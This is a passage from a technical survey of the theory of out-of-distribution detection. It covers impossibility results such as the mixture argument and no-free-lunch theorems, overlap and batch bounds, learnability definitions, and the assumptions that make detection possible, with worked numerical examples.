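1. For each score value that leaves the input undetermined, split the inputs that share it into two groups, each with positive probability under P.
2. Multiply the probability of the first group by a number λ between 0 and 1.
3. Rescale both groups so that the score value keeps its original total probability.
4. Leave all other score values alone.

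The first groups have lost probability, so Q differs from P, but each score value is as likely under Q as under P. If A and C form the first groups and λ is 0.5, the probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.267, 0.533, 0.067 and 0.133. Zhang and colleagues keep λ above zero, so Q can produce every input that P can. The Q in the table is the extreme case in which B and D lose all their probability.

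They also give a continuous example. Let P be the standard Gaussian in two dimensions, whose density p(x) depends only on the distance from the centre. One outlier distribution, Q, draws a point from P and flips the sign of its second coordinate if the two coordinates have opposite signs. Another, R, moves each point to the diagonal without changing its distance from the centre. The point (1, −2) becomes (1, 2) under Q and (1.58, 1.58) under R, and log p(x) is −4.34 at all three points. So no rule based on p(x), including a typicality test, can detect either distribution.

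Other rules can detect both Q and R. Flagging points whose coordinates have the same sign catches everything from Q, with a 50% false alarm rate. Flagging points whose coordinates are exactly equal catches everything from R and almost surely raises no false alarms.

Proposition 1 does not apply to a score that gives every input a different value. Such scores exist because a single number can encode a whole input. For example, interleaving the decimal digits of two coordinates turns (0.12, 0.34) into 0.1324. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, uses a one-to-one map to turn entire continuous functions into single real numbers. Scores used in practice, however, give some different inputs the same value. A 32-bit score has only about 4 billion possible values, far fewer than there are possible photographs.

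### The mixture argument

A simpler argument covers every detector, including those that use the whole input. Choose a set B of inputs whose probability b under P lies strictly between 0 and 1. Let one outlier distribution be P restricted to B, and let the other be P restricted to the remaining inputs. Drawing from P is the same as drawing from the first with probability b and from the second otherwise. For any detector, therefore,

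a = b × (detection rate on the first) + (1−b) × (detection rate on the second).

The two detection rates average to a, so at least one of them is at most a.

*A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) illustrates this with P uniform between 0 and 1 and outliers uniform on either the lower or the upper half of that range. A detector that flags readings below 0.05 has a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 10% of outliers from the lower half and none from the upper half. Knowing both outlier distributions exactly does not help a developer who doesn't know which one the outliers come from.

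A detector can also miss every outlier. Suppose it always accepts pictures of tabby cats, which P sometimes produces. If the outlier distribution Q is P restricted to tabbies, the detector flags none of the inputs from Q.

Flagging every input at random with the same probability a gives a detection rate of exactly a against every Q. If the outlier family contains the two parts of P, no detector with the same false alarm rate can guarantee a higher detection rate, so random flagging is optimal in the worst case. If the family contains P restricted to every possible set, any optimal detector must assign a flagging probability of exactly a to almost every input that P produces. If it flagged some of them less often, its detection rate against P restricted to those inputs would be below a.

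A detector can improve on purely random flagging by flagging every input outside the support of P, which causes no false alarms, and flagging at random inside it. This guarantees the same minimum detection rate and catches every outlier outside the support.

The same argument applies to AUROC. Because ties count as half, as in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the AUROC is 0.5 when both inputs come from P. The AUROCs against the two parts of P, weighted by b and 1−b, therefore average to 0.5, so at least one is at most 0.5. In the example with two halves, using the reading as the score gives an AUROC of 0.75 against the upper half and 0.25 against the lower half.

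### What the proofs leave open

The two proofs show that no detector beats chance against every Q, but they don't rule out detecting outliers from a particular Q. For example, the previous section's best detector for N(4,1) still catches 99% of outliers from that distribution.

One detector can be uniformly better than another, even though none beats chance against every outlier distribution. Zhang and colleagues write that no score can be uniformly better than another without assumptions about outliers, but this is too strong if Q can produce inputs outside the support of P. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1. One detector flags inputs from 0.95 to 1, and a second flags those and everything outside the interval from 0 to 1. They have the same false alarm rate, but the second does at least as well against every Q and catches outliers between 2 and 3, which the first misses.

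The claim holds for outliers restricted to sets that P can produce. If two detectors have the same false alarm rate and one flags some such set more often than the other does, it must flag another such set less often.

A limited outlier family can also allow a useful guarantee. The previous section used the standard bell curve as P and considered two outlier distributions, the narrow bell curve N(0, 0.1²) and N(4,1). The best detector for each caught essentially none of the other's outliers. A detector that flags readings between −0.056 and 0.056 and readings above 2.54 also has a false alarm rate of 5%, and it catches 42% of the narrow outliers and 93% of those from N(4,1). The mixture argument doesn't apply because no mixture of these two distributions equals P.

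### Averaging over outlier distributions

A developer who finds some outlier distributions more plausible than others can maximize the average detection rate, weighted by plausibility, instead of the worst-case rate. Statisticians call this criterion weighted average power. *Approximate Least-Favorable Distributions and Nearly Optimal Tests via Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2025) uses the term for reducing many alternatives to a single one.

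The reduction works because the detection rate is linear in Q. If Q₁ has weight 0.3 and Q₂ has weight 0.7, the average detection rate is the rate against the mixture 0.3Q₁ + 0.7Q₂. In general, it is the rate against the mean outlier distribution, Q̄. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the detector with the highest average rate ranks inputs by q̄(x)/p(x). The detector that caught 42% and 93% is the best one for equal weights. Its average detection rate is 68%, compared with about 50% for the detector built only for N(4,1).

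If Q̄ is uniform, Bishop's low-likelihood rule is the best detector on average, even if the individual outlier distributions are not uniform. In the example with four inputs, suppose a fault always produces the same input, which is equally likely to be any of the four. Then Q̄ gives each input probability 0.25. Flagging C and D has a false alarm rate of 20% and catches all outliers for two of the four possible faults, so its average detection rate is 50%. For the other two faults, it catches nothing. Random flagging with the same false alarm rate catches 20% of outliers for every fault, so it does worse on average but better in the worst case.

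*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the uniform assumption as one a developer could adopt when they know nothing about likely outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that the true density ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier trained to separate P from uniform noise would. For images, a draw from the uniform distribution over all possible pixel values is almost certain to look like static. A high average under this assumption therefore mostly reflects success at detecting static and is little evidence that a detector can detect airplanes or house numbers.

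The mixture argument is the special case Q̄ = P, in which every detector with false alarm rate a has an average detection rate of exactly a. If Q̄ differs from P, some set of inputs has higher probability under Q̄ than under P, and a detector that flags that set beats chance on average.

This result differs from a theorem about learning algorithms that David Wolpert published in 1996. Wolpert averaged uniformly over all possible rules for labelling inputs and found that every algorithm has the same average error on inputs outside its training set. With two labels, for example, each unseen label is equally likely to be either one, whatever the algorithm predicts. Although no detector is guaranteed to beat chance, detectors can still differ in their performance averaged uniformly over outliers, because P stays fixed and is usually not uniform.

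### The overlap bound

Even a detector built for a known Q can beat chance only to the extent that Q differs from P. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for disjoint supports. The false alarm rate and the detection rate are the probabilities of the flagged set under P and under Q, so

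detection rate − a ≤ TV(P, Q).

*Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017) notes that natural transformations leave this distance unchanged, so the distance avoids the coordinate problem that affects densities. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the bound to detectors of machine-written text. As a language model's output becomes more like human writing, the distance shrinks, and so does the largest advantage over chance that a detector can have.

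The bound is often loose at low false alarm rates. If P = N(0,1) and Q = N(0.5,1), the total variation distance between them is 0.20, so the bound allows a detector with a 5% false alarm rate to catch up to 25% of outliers. The best detector with that false alarm rate catches 13%.

The corresponding limit for AUROC is ½ + TV − TV²/2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) presents this formula as the AUROC of the best possible detector, but in general it is only an upper limit. In the example with four inputs, TV is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.875, but the best possible score, which ranks A and C above B and D, has an AUROC of 0.75.

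Even if every possible Q is far from P, one detector may not be able to handle them all. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* gives an example in which P is uniform between 0 and 1 and the outliers have density 1 + sin(2kπx), which forms k smooth stripes, where k is an unknown whole number. Each possible Q is at a distance of 1/π, or about 0.32, from P. (The paper prints 2/π, which omits the usual factor of one half.) If k is known, flagging the dense half of every stripe catches 82% of outliers at a false alarm rate of 50%.

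If k is unknown, the patterns largely cancel when averaged. The mean of the first 10,000 patterns is within 0.004 of P, so by linearity and the overlap bound, every detector has a detection rate below a + 0.004 against at least one of them. A bound of this type limits the worst-case error for two families of distributions by the distance between a mixture from each. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) calls it a standard fact.

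Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, trace the exact version of this result to a 1955 paper by Kraft, who credited Lucien Le Cam. For a known P, the largest gap a detector can guarantee between its detection rate and its false alarm rate equals the distance from P to the closest mixture of the allowed outlier distributions. If no mixture is closest, the gap equals the greatest lower bound of the distances from P to those mixtures. The result requires all the distributions to have densities with respect to a common measure of volume.

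A stuck sensor shows why this requirement matters. Suppose normal readings are uniform between 0 and 1, and a broken sensor always reports the same unknown value. Any mixture of finitely many such faults is at the maximum distance of 1 from P, because P gives those exact values probability 0. The 1955 formula would therefore imply that a perfect detector exists. But a detector's average detection rate over all possible stuck values is exactly a, so no detector can guarantee a higher rate. Larsson and colleagues discuss this example with the two hypotheses exchanged. Their general theorem covers it by also including certain limits of mixtures, which may not be ordinary probability distributions.

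### Several statistics for one input

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends Proposition 1 to two outlier distributions. Under the same condition, Q₁ and Q₂ can differ from P and from each other while the score has the same distribution under all three. The proof constructs Q₁ by reducing the first group's probability and Q₂ by reducing the second group's. In the four-input example with λ = 0.5, the inputs have probabilities 0.267, 0.533, 0.067 and 0.133 under Q₁, and 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067 under Q₂. A detector that uses only the score cannot detect either outlier distribution or tell the two apart.

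The paper's remedy, DISC, measures several properties of each image instead of one. It adds noise to the image at various levels, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and compares the result with the original by pixel values, local structure, texture and other measures. The table compares DISC with a common score that measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class, and with a combination of ten existing scores. "Type accuracy" is how often a small classifier, trained on labelled examples of each type of outlier, identified the type correctly.

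| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Type accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet | Type accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance to nearest class (Mahalanobis) | 0.842 | 0.496 | 0.640 | 0.190 |
| Ten existing scores combined | – | 0.708 | – | 0.337 |
| DISC | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.740 | 0.620 |

On CIFAR-10, DISC was slightly worse than the single score at detecting outliers but much better at identifying their type. The ten combined scores identified types almost as well, so most of DISC's gain on CIFAR-10 seems to come from using several numbers instead of one. On ImageNet, DISC's own measurements added much more.

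Combining several statistics can reveal differences that one alone misses. In the Gaussian example, adding the signs of the coordinates to log p(x) makes Q detectable. But the general limit remains, because the mixture argument applies even to a detector that uses every property of the input. The type classifier also had examples of each kind of outlier, so its outlier family was restricted.

### Batches of inputs

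Testing several inputs from the same source can overcome the mixture argument. Suppose again that P is uniform between 0 and 1 and that Q is uniform on one unknown half. A detector that flags a batch when all its readings fall in the same half will catch every batch of outliers, whichever half they come from. A batch of n readings from P triggers a false alarm with probability 2^(1−n), which is 100% for one reading and 3.1% for six.

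The mixture argument fails here because batches from P usually contain readings from both halves, so mixing batches entirely in the lower half with batches entirely in the upper half does not reproduce them. The failure is even clearer for the stuck sensor. A detector cannot tell from one reading whether the sensor is stuck at an unknown value, but it can tell from two identical readings, with almost no risk of a false alarm.

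If P and Q are known and their distance is δ, a batch size on the order of 1/δ² is enough for reliable detection. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* proves this by counting how many inputs fall in a set that has probability r under P and r + δ under Q. The detector flags the batch if their share exceeds r + δ/2. As the batch grows, the share approaches r if the inputs come from P and r + δ if they come from Q.

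Fewer inputs can be enough, depending on how P and Q differ. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) gives a formula, accurate up to constant factors, for the distance between the distributions of whole batches. Two cases with δ = 0.04 show how much this distance can vary:

- If P = N(0,1) and Q = N(0.1,1), the distance between batches of 100 is 0.38.
- If Q is the same as P except that 4% of its inputs are ones P never produces, the distance between batches of 100 is 0.98.

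These gains require every input in the batch to come from the same source. If only 1% of incoming inputs are outliers, the incoming mixture is within a distance of 0.01 of P, so detecting the change takes far more data. Detecting it would also not identify which inputs to withhold from the classifier.

Batches do not remove the need for assumptions about Q. For example, if P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, we can divide the interval into a million equal cells and make each possible Q uniform over a randomly chosen half of every cell. Each Q is then at a distance of 0.5 from P, but in a batch of 100 readings, the chance that any two share a cell is only about 0.5%. When no two share a cell, a batch from a randomly chosen Q has the same distribution as a batch from P. So no test can beat chance by more than about half a percentage point, averaged over these outlier distributions.

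Barron (1989), in *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, shows that when the effective number of cells is of the same order as the batch size, some tests have error rates that fall exponentially for all outliers that differ from P by a fixed total amount across the cells. No test achieves this if the number of cells grows faster than the batch size. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proposes a batch test with a similar limit for models that make predictions from tables. The test guarantees the false alarm rate without assumptions about Q, but its theoretical guarantee on detection needs P and Q to be well separated.

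A test can also keep collecting inputs until it has enough evidence. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) seeks tests of this kind that eventually detect every alternative in a particular model of contaminated data. It criticizes worst-case designs because they can be slow when the actual Q is easier to detect than the worst-case Q. In the cell example, though, finer cells would make the wait longer, so no fixed batch size is enough for every Q.

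Janssen's result describes how a test has to divide its attention among possible departures from P. Consider departures in mutually orthogonal directions, such as stripe patterns with different numbers of stripes. Let K be the largest strength of departure considered, scaled so that larger batches come with proportionally subtler departures. For each direction, take the largest gap between the detection rate and a at any strength up to K, and square it. The sum of these squares is at most

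a(1−a)(exp(K²) − 1).

For a = 0.05 and K = 2, the limit is 2.55. A test designed for one known direction catches 64% of batches at that strength. Each direction in which a test catches half the batches uses (0.50 − 0.05)² = 0.2025 of the limit, so no test can catch half in more than 12 of the infinitely many directions. Because of the scaling, the limit is the same for every batch size. Janssen proves the limit exactly for a specially constructed family of distributions on the real line and for the large-sample limit of the general problem.

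Even general-purpose tests are therefore better at detecting some outliers than others. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of readings below each value with the share expected under P. Given enough data, it detects any fixed departure from a continuous P on the real line. But at a given batch size, it is roughly most sensitive to shifts in the median. Janssen recommends that statisticians learn which departures their tests detect best and choose tests according to the departures they expect.

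## What a finite training sample cannot reveal

If P and Q have disjoint supports, a developer who knows P exactly can detect every outlier without a false alarm. In practice the developer has only a sample from P. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, P is uniform over a random half of them, and Q is uniform over the other half. The developer knows all this except which inputs belong to which half, and receives 1,000 training samples from P.

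The sample contains about 999 different inputs, since about one draw repeats an earlier one. That is 0.2% of the 500,000 inputs that P can produce. Of the 999,001 inputs the developer has not seen, 499,001 belong to P and 500,000 to Q, and nothing in the sample distinguishes the two groups. The table shows three ways to treat the unseen inputs, with π = 0.5.

| Treatment of unseen inputs | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Error |
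|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept all | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Flag each with probability ½ | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.4995 |
| Flag all | 0.998 | 1 | 0.499 |

No method has an average error below 0.499 or an average AUROC above 0.501 across all the ways of splitting the inputs. Halving the error takes about 347,000 samples. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so no real training set could cover a useful share of them.

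### When detection counts as learnable

The error in the table is the risk, the expected share of wrong verdicts:

risk = (1−π) × false alarm rate + π × miss rate,

where the miss rate is one minus the detection rate.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, adapted the standard theory of learning from labelled examples to outlier detection. Their definition starts from a family of allowed pairs P, Q and a class of detectors from which an algorithm may choose. Detection is learnable under risk if some algorithm, after training on n samples from P, has an expected risk within ε(n) of the lowest risk that any detector in the class can achieve. The same algorithm must do this for every allowed pair, with a margin ε(n) that shrinks to zero as n grows. Their detectors also sort accepted inputs into classes, such as cats and dogs, but most of the results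 below need only the choice between accepting and flagging.

In a 2024 paper, Fang and colleagues add a definition for AUROC. It replaces the class of detectors with a class of scores and requires the algorithm's expected AUROC to approach the highest AUROC any score in the class can achieve.

In both definitions, ε(n) is the same for every allowed pair, so one sample size has to be enough for all of them. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability. They also define a weaker property, non-uniform learnability, in which the number of samples can depend on P. The algorithm determines when to stop sampling. It must stop with probability 1 and, with any desired level of confidence, return a detector close to the best one.

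The difference between uniform and non-uniform learnability matters even for simple inputs. Suppose inputs are whole numbers, and the developer knows only that P and Q have disjoint supports. An algorithm that accepts only the numbers it has seen never misses an outlier. For every P, it can keep sampling until almost all new draws from P are numbers it has seen, so detection is non-uniformly learnable. It isn't uniformly learnable, because P could be spread evenly over arbitrarily many numbers, so any fixed sample size is too small for some P.

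Garov and Chaudhuri define the loss as 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, which would make the risk the share of correct verdicts. This is a slip, since their proofs use the usual definition, with 1 for a wrong verdict.

### The linear condition

Training samples from P contain no information about the outlier share π, so Fang and colleagues ask for an algorithm that works for every π without being given its value. This requirement alone rules out many families.

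Averaged over training samples, a trained detector has some false alarm rate A and some miss rate M. Neither depends on π, so the risk (1−π)A + πM is a straight line when plotted against π. If detection is learnable, these lines approach the lowest achievable risk at every π as the sample grows, and the lowest achievable risk must then be a straight line too. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition:

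lowest risk = (1−π) × lowest false alarm rate + π × lowest miss rate.

Each "lowest" value refers to the whole class of detectors, so different detectors may achieve the three values. The condition is necessary for learnability under risk whenever the family allows every π. If the family contains only one pair P, Q, the condition is also sufficient.

Overlap between P and Q usually breaks the linear condition. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. The only readings that could come from either are those between 0.5 and 1, which make up half of each distribution. Accepting them gives a risk of 0.5π, and flagging them gives 0.5(1−π). The lowest risk is the smaller of these, so it rises from 0 at π = 0 to 0.25 at π = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at π = 1. The linear condition would require it to be 0 throughout, because it is 0 at both ends.

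Fang and colleagues plotted both kinds of risk for simulated data, using an energy-score detector trained on 15,000 to 25,000 points. When P and Q overlapped, the lowest achievable risk was a bent line, which the detector's straight line could not match. The formula above guarantees that the detector's line is straight, so the plot illustrates the argument without testing it.

More data would not help in this example, because even a developer who knew P and Q exactly would need to know π to choose the best detector. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that the argument fails if π is fixed and known, and that some families with overlapping supports are then learnable.

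Knowing π makes no difference if the class contains a perfect detector for every allowed pair, because an algorithm that reaches a low enough risk at one known π is guaranteed a low risk at every other π. Suppose an algorithm reaches a risk of 0.001 at π = 0.1. Its false alarm rate is then at most about 0.0011 and its miss rate at most 0.01, so its risk is at most 0.01 for any other π.

### Families that contain every distribution

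If the family contains every pair P, Q, detection is not learnable under risk for any class with at least two different detectors. Two different detectors disagree about some input x, and Fang and colleagues prove the result with a P and Q that both always produce x. One detector then has no false alarms and the other has no misses, so the linear condition requires the lowest risk to be 0. But any verdict on x is wrong for one of the two sources, so the lowest risk is the smaller of π and 1−π.

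P and Q are identical in this proof, so no detector could tell them apart, but the same argument also covers any overlapping pair for which some detector in the class has no false alarms and another has no misses. It may not apply when the detector must also tell cats from dogs and those two classes overlap, because some errors on in-distribution inputs are then unavoidable. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some of these cases, even when the in-distribution inputs overlap with the outliers.

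AUROC does not depend on π, so its impossibility theorem needs a different argument. It applies to any class in which one score ranks an input x as more outlying than x′ and another score ranks them the other way round. Suppose P produces x and x′ equally often, and compare two outlier distributions:

- If Q always produces x, a score that ranks x higher has an AUROC of 0.75. It wins against x′ and ties with x.
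- If Q always produces x′, the opposite ranking has an AUROC of 0.75.

An equal mixture of the two outlier distributions is P itself, so by the mixture argument any single score has an AUROC at least 0.25 below the best achievable against one of them. The training data are the same in both cases, so they provide no basis for choosing between the rankings.

### Disjoint supports and simple detectors

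Requiring disjoint supports removes these examples, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection can still be unlearnable. Their theorem uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures the flexibility of a class of detectors. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some detector in the class accepts the first group and flags the second. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

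For example, detectors that accept one interval of readings and flag everything else have a VC dimension of 2. They can produce all four patterns of verdicts on the readings 1 and 3, but they cannot produce all eight patterns on any three readings, because they cannot accept the lowest and highest while flagging the middle one. In the million-input example, the detectors that accept exactly half of the inputs have a VC dimension of 500,000.

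Detection is not learnable under risk for the family of all pairs with disjoint supports if the class of detectors has three properties:

- For every input, some detector in the class flags it.
- The VC dimension is finite.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector in the class can accept.

The interval detectors have all three properties. Suppose P produces 1 and 3 equally often and Q always produces 2. Accepting the interval from 1 to 3 gives a risk of π, and accepting only the reading 1 gives a risk of (1−π)/2. The lowest risk in the class is the smaller of these two. It is 0 at π = 0 and π = 1 but 1/3 at π = 1/3, so the linear condition fails even though the supports are disjoint.

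A similar pattern exists for any such class. The general proof starts with a set of inputs that is larger than the VC dimension and that one detector accepts in full. A counting argument shows that some pattern of verdicts on this set, with both accepted and flagged inputs, matches no detector in the class. Let P be uniform over the inputs accepted in this pattern and Q uniform over those flagged. The detector that accepts the whole set has no false alarms, and some detector flags each outlier on its own, but no single detector accepts every input from P and flags every input from Q. An extension of the linear condition to several outlier distributions then fails.

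The 2024 paper proves a similar theorem for AUROC under three conditions. For every input, the class must contain a score that ranks that input as more outlying than all others. The scores' comparisons between pairs of inputs must have a finite VC dimension d. There must also be at least (28d+14) log(14d+7) possible inputs, which is about 1,470 for d = 10 if the logarithm is natural.

Fang and colleagues note that neural networks of a fixed size generally have finite VC dimension, so the theorem for risk applies to them when inputs are continuous. But Garov and Chaudhuri observe that the theorem's proof depends on the class being too simple to contain the right detector. The proof therefore leaves open whether a richer class would solve the problem.

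### No free lunch

The million-input example suggests that it would not, since the developer there could use any detector at all. Garov and Chaudhuri turn this idea into a general theorem. They define VC dimension for a family of pairs (P, Q) instead of a class of detectors. A family shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, it includes a pair where the support of P contains all of the first group and none of the second, and the support of Q contains all of the second and none of the first.

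Their no-free-lunch theorem states that detection is not uniformly learnable if the family has infinite VC dimension and is closed under mass shifting. The second condition means that if a pair is allowed, so is every other pair with the same two supports, however the probability is spread over them. The proof is as follows:

1. Suppose N samples are enough. Choose 3N inputs that the family shatters.
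2. Pick 2N of them at random and spread nearly all of P's probability evenly over them. Spread nearly all of Q's evenly over the other N. Closure under mass shifting guarantees that this pair is allowed.
3. The sample reveals at most N of the 2N in-distribution inputs. At least N others remain unseen, and the algorithm cannot tell them from the N outliers.
4. Accepting all the unseen inputs misses nearly every outlier, for a risk of about π. Flagging them all gives a false alarm rate of about one half or more, for a risk of at least about (1−π)/2. Flagging only some of them gives a weighted average of the two risks.

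The average risk is therefore at least the smaller of π and (1−π)/2, however large N is. At π = 0.5, this lower bound is 0.25. Replacing the 3N inputs with a much larger number, half of them outliers, raises the bound towards the smaller of π and 1−π, which is why the error in the million-input example was close to one half.

Closure under mass shifting is needed because some families with infinite VC dimension are easy to learn. Suppose every allowed P assigns probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to different whole numbers, which can be any whole numbers. A sample of 1,000 then covers about 99.86% of P's probability on average. If the two distributions in every allowed pair have disjoint supports, accepting only the numbers in the sample works well for every pair.

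Closure also fails if every allowed distribution must have a density, because such distributions can't assign positive probability to single points. Garov and Chaudhuri extend the theorem to these families by replacing the points with small, separate regions.

### One missing number

This kind of failure also occurs in ordinary classification, where the training data include labelled outliers. If the developer in the million-input example received 1,000 labelled inputs from an equal mixture of P and Q, the error would still be about 0.4995, because one input's label gives almost no information about the labels of the others. To see what is specific to outlier detection, we need a problem that is easy to learn when outliers are labelled.

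Let P be uniform over the whole numbers from 1 to a million, excluding one unknown number m, and let Q always produce m. Garov and Chaudhuri use a similar example. The class of detectors that flag exactly one number and accept the rest has VC dimension 1, because a detector in it can flag any single number but never two.

This problem is trivial with labelled examples of both kinds. Even at π = 0.01, a sample of 1,000 contains at least one outlier with probability above 99.99%, and one outlier is enough to identify m. But with 1,000 samples from P alone, about 999,000 numbers remain unseen, and any of them could be m. A detector that flags one of them will almost certainly miss every outlier, while one that flags them all will catch every outlier but have a false alarm rate of 99.9%. At π = 0.5, both detectors have an error rate close to one half.

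In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees uniform learnability. With high probability, all classifiers in the class simultaneously have error rates on a large sample that are close to their true risks. An algorithm can therefore choose the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample.

A training sample from P contains no outliers, so it can reveal a detector's false alarms but not the outliers it misses. None of the 999,000 detectors that each flag one unseen number makes an error on the sample, yet one of them is perfect and the others miss every outlier.

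### Continuous inputs

An algorithm could eventually find m by sampling until only one number was still missing. With continuous readings, waiting does not help. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the family of all pairs with disjoint supports is then not even non-uniformly learnable. A slightly adjusted version of their construction uses two kinds of pair:

- P is uniform between 0 and 1, and Q always produces 2.
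- P is uniform between 0 and 1 except for a tiny gap centred on an unknown value y, and the probability missing from the gap sits on the reading 3. Q always produces y.

Suppose an algorithm stops after 1,000 samples when P has no gap. If P has a gap of width 10⁻⁶, the chance that 1,000 samples include the reading 3 is only 0.1%. Without that reading, the sample looks like one from the P without a gap, so the algorithm stops at the same point and returns the same detector. An algorithm that samples for longer can detect this gap, but it must still stop when there is no gap, so it will miss a narrower gap.

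The same construction disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Fang and colleagues conjectured that detection is learnable if the class is learnable from labelled examples and a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each P and any chosen margin, a single detector in the class comes within that margin of both the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate for every Q allowed with that P.

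The class of detectors that each flag exactly one reading has VC dimension 1, so it is learnable from labelled examples. It also satisfies the compatibility condition, because each P is paired with only one Q, which always produces the same reading, and the detector that flags only that reading is perfect. Detection is still not learnable, because the learner can almost never tell from the sample which reading to flag.

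In Garov and Chaudhuri's own version, each detector accepts everything between 0 and 1 except one point. These detectors are not quite perfect, because they flag the reading 3, which P sometimes produces. The version also pairs the same P with outliers at different points in the gap, and no detector in the class flags all of those points. Centring the gap on y and letting the detectors accept 3 solves both problems.

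### How much error is unavoidable

Garov and Chaudhuri also calculate a lower limit on the risk. Let c be the average probability that the trained detector accepts a reading between 0 and 1 when P has no gap. Suppose the algorithm's expected risk is at most r for every allowed pair.

When P has no gap, the false alarm rate is 1−c, so r ≥ (1−π)(1−c). When there is a very narrow gap, the algorithm behaves almost exactly as before, so it accepts y with an average probability of about c over the possible values of y. Each of these acceptances is a miss, so r ≥ πc, or c ≤ r/π. Combining the two inequalities gives

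r ≥ (1−π)(1−r/π), and therefore r ≥ π(1−π).

The second step ignores the false alarms that occur when there is a gap, and including them gives a stronger limit. The average risk becomes about πc + (1−π)(1−c), a weighted average of π and 1−π, so no algorithm can guarantee a risk below min(π, 1−π). A developer who knows π can achieve this risk without training data by accepting every input if π is below one half and flagging every input otherwise.

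| Outlier share π | Garov and Chaudhuri's limit, π(1−π) | Risk without training data, min(π, 1−π) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

The published limit is thus only half the true value at π = 0.5 but almost exact when outliers are rare.

These limits concern the worst pair in the family. Garov and Chaudhuri note that nobody chooses benchmark datasets to defeat a particular detector, and they suggest that average-case analysis may give more positive results. Whether it does depends on which pairs are likely. The error of 0.499 in the million-input example is already an average over all possible splits, and it is so high because a random split has no pattern to learn. If similar inputs usually came from the same distribution, a detector could learn about far more than 999 of the million inputs from 1,000 samples.

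## Assumptions and extra data that make detection possible

A developer can learn about unseen inputs from a training sample only by assuming a connection between them. Garov and Chaudhuri propose a general rule for using such an assumption. The assumption allows certain pairs of a training distribution P and an outlier distribution Q. The rule accepts an input only if it lies outside the support of Q in every allowed pair whose P could have produced the sample. If the assumption is true, the rule never misses an outlier, so its only errors are false alarms. If the developer assumes only that the supports of P and Q are disjoint, the rule accepts just the training points, but stronger assumptions let it accept more inputs.

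### A gap between the supports

If the supports of P and Q are more than a known distance τ apart, no outlier can lie within τ of a training point. A detector can therefore safely accept every input within τ of a training point.

With τ = 1 and training readings of 1.0, 2.5 and 7.0, the detector accepts any reading within 1 of a training reading, which covers 0 to 3.5 and 6 to 8. It flags a reading of 5.0, which is a false alarm if P can produce that reading. Another training reading at 4.6 would prevent this false alarm, because the detector would then also accept readings from 3.6 to 5.6. The detector accepts 3.2, and an outlier there would violate the assumption because it would be only 0.7 from the training reading of 2.5.

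If the developer also knows that the support of P has a diameter below R, one sample size is enough for every P, so detection is uniformly learnable. In d dimensions, the proof is as follows:

1. Cover the support with M small cubes whose diagonal is τ. At most (2R√d/τ)^d cubes are needed.
2. One training point in a cube makes the detector accept the whole cube.
3. Ignore cubes with probability below ε/M under P. Together they hold less than ε.
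4. Each remaining cube is still empty after N samples with probability at most exp(−εN/M).
5. Therefore (M/ε) ln(M/δ) samples keep the false alarm rate at or below ε with probability at least 1−δ.

(Garov and Chaudhuri print ln(M/ε), which gives the stated confidence only if δ is at least ε.)

For R = 10, τ = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,400 samples in one dimension, 155,000 in two and 9 × 10²⁰ in ten. These are upper limits, and far fewer samples are enough if the data occupy only a few of the cubes.

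Without a known R, detection is only non-uniformly learnable. P could be spread evenly over arbitrarily many points spaced 2τ apart, with Q on other points of the same grid, which recreates the million-input example. An algorithm can still adapt to P. With 97.5% confidence, a ball centered on the first training point and extending to the farthest of the next 148 holds at least 97.5% of P. The algorithm can then apply the bounded method inside that ball.

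Fang and colleagues had already stated that detection is learnable across such a gap when the input space is closed and bounded, and that a detector based on nearest-neighbour distances succeeds there. Flagging inputs more than τ from their nearest training point is the same rule as above.

In practice, τ is hard to choose. The detector accepts outliers if τ is too large and needs more data if τ is too small. In ten dimensions, halving τ multiplies the number of cubes by 1,024. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a gap may exist in the features of a suitably trained network, but a network can also close a gap by merging inputs.

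### Smooth densities

Garov and Chaudhuri show that smoothness can replace a known gap. A density f is Hölder continuous if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ

for all x and y, with fixed constants C and γ. If γ = 1, C is a limit on how steeply the density can rise or fall.

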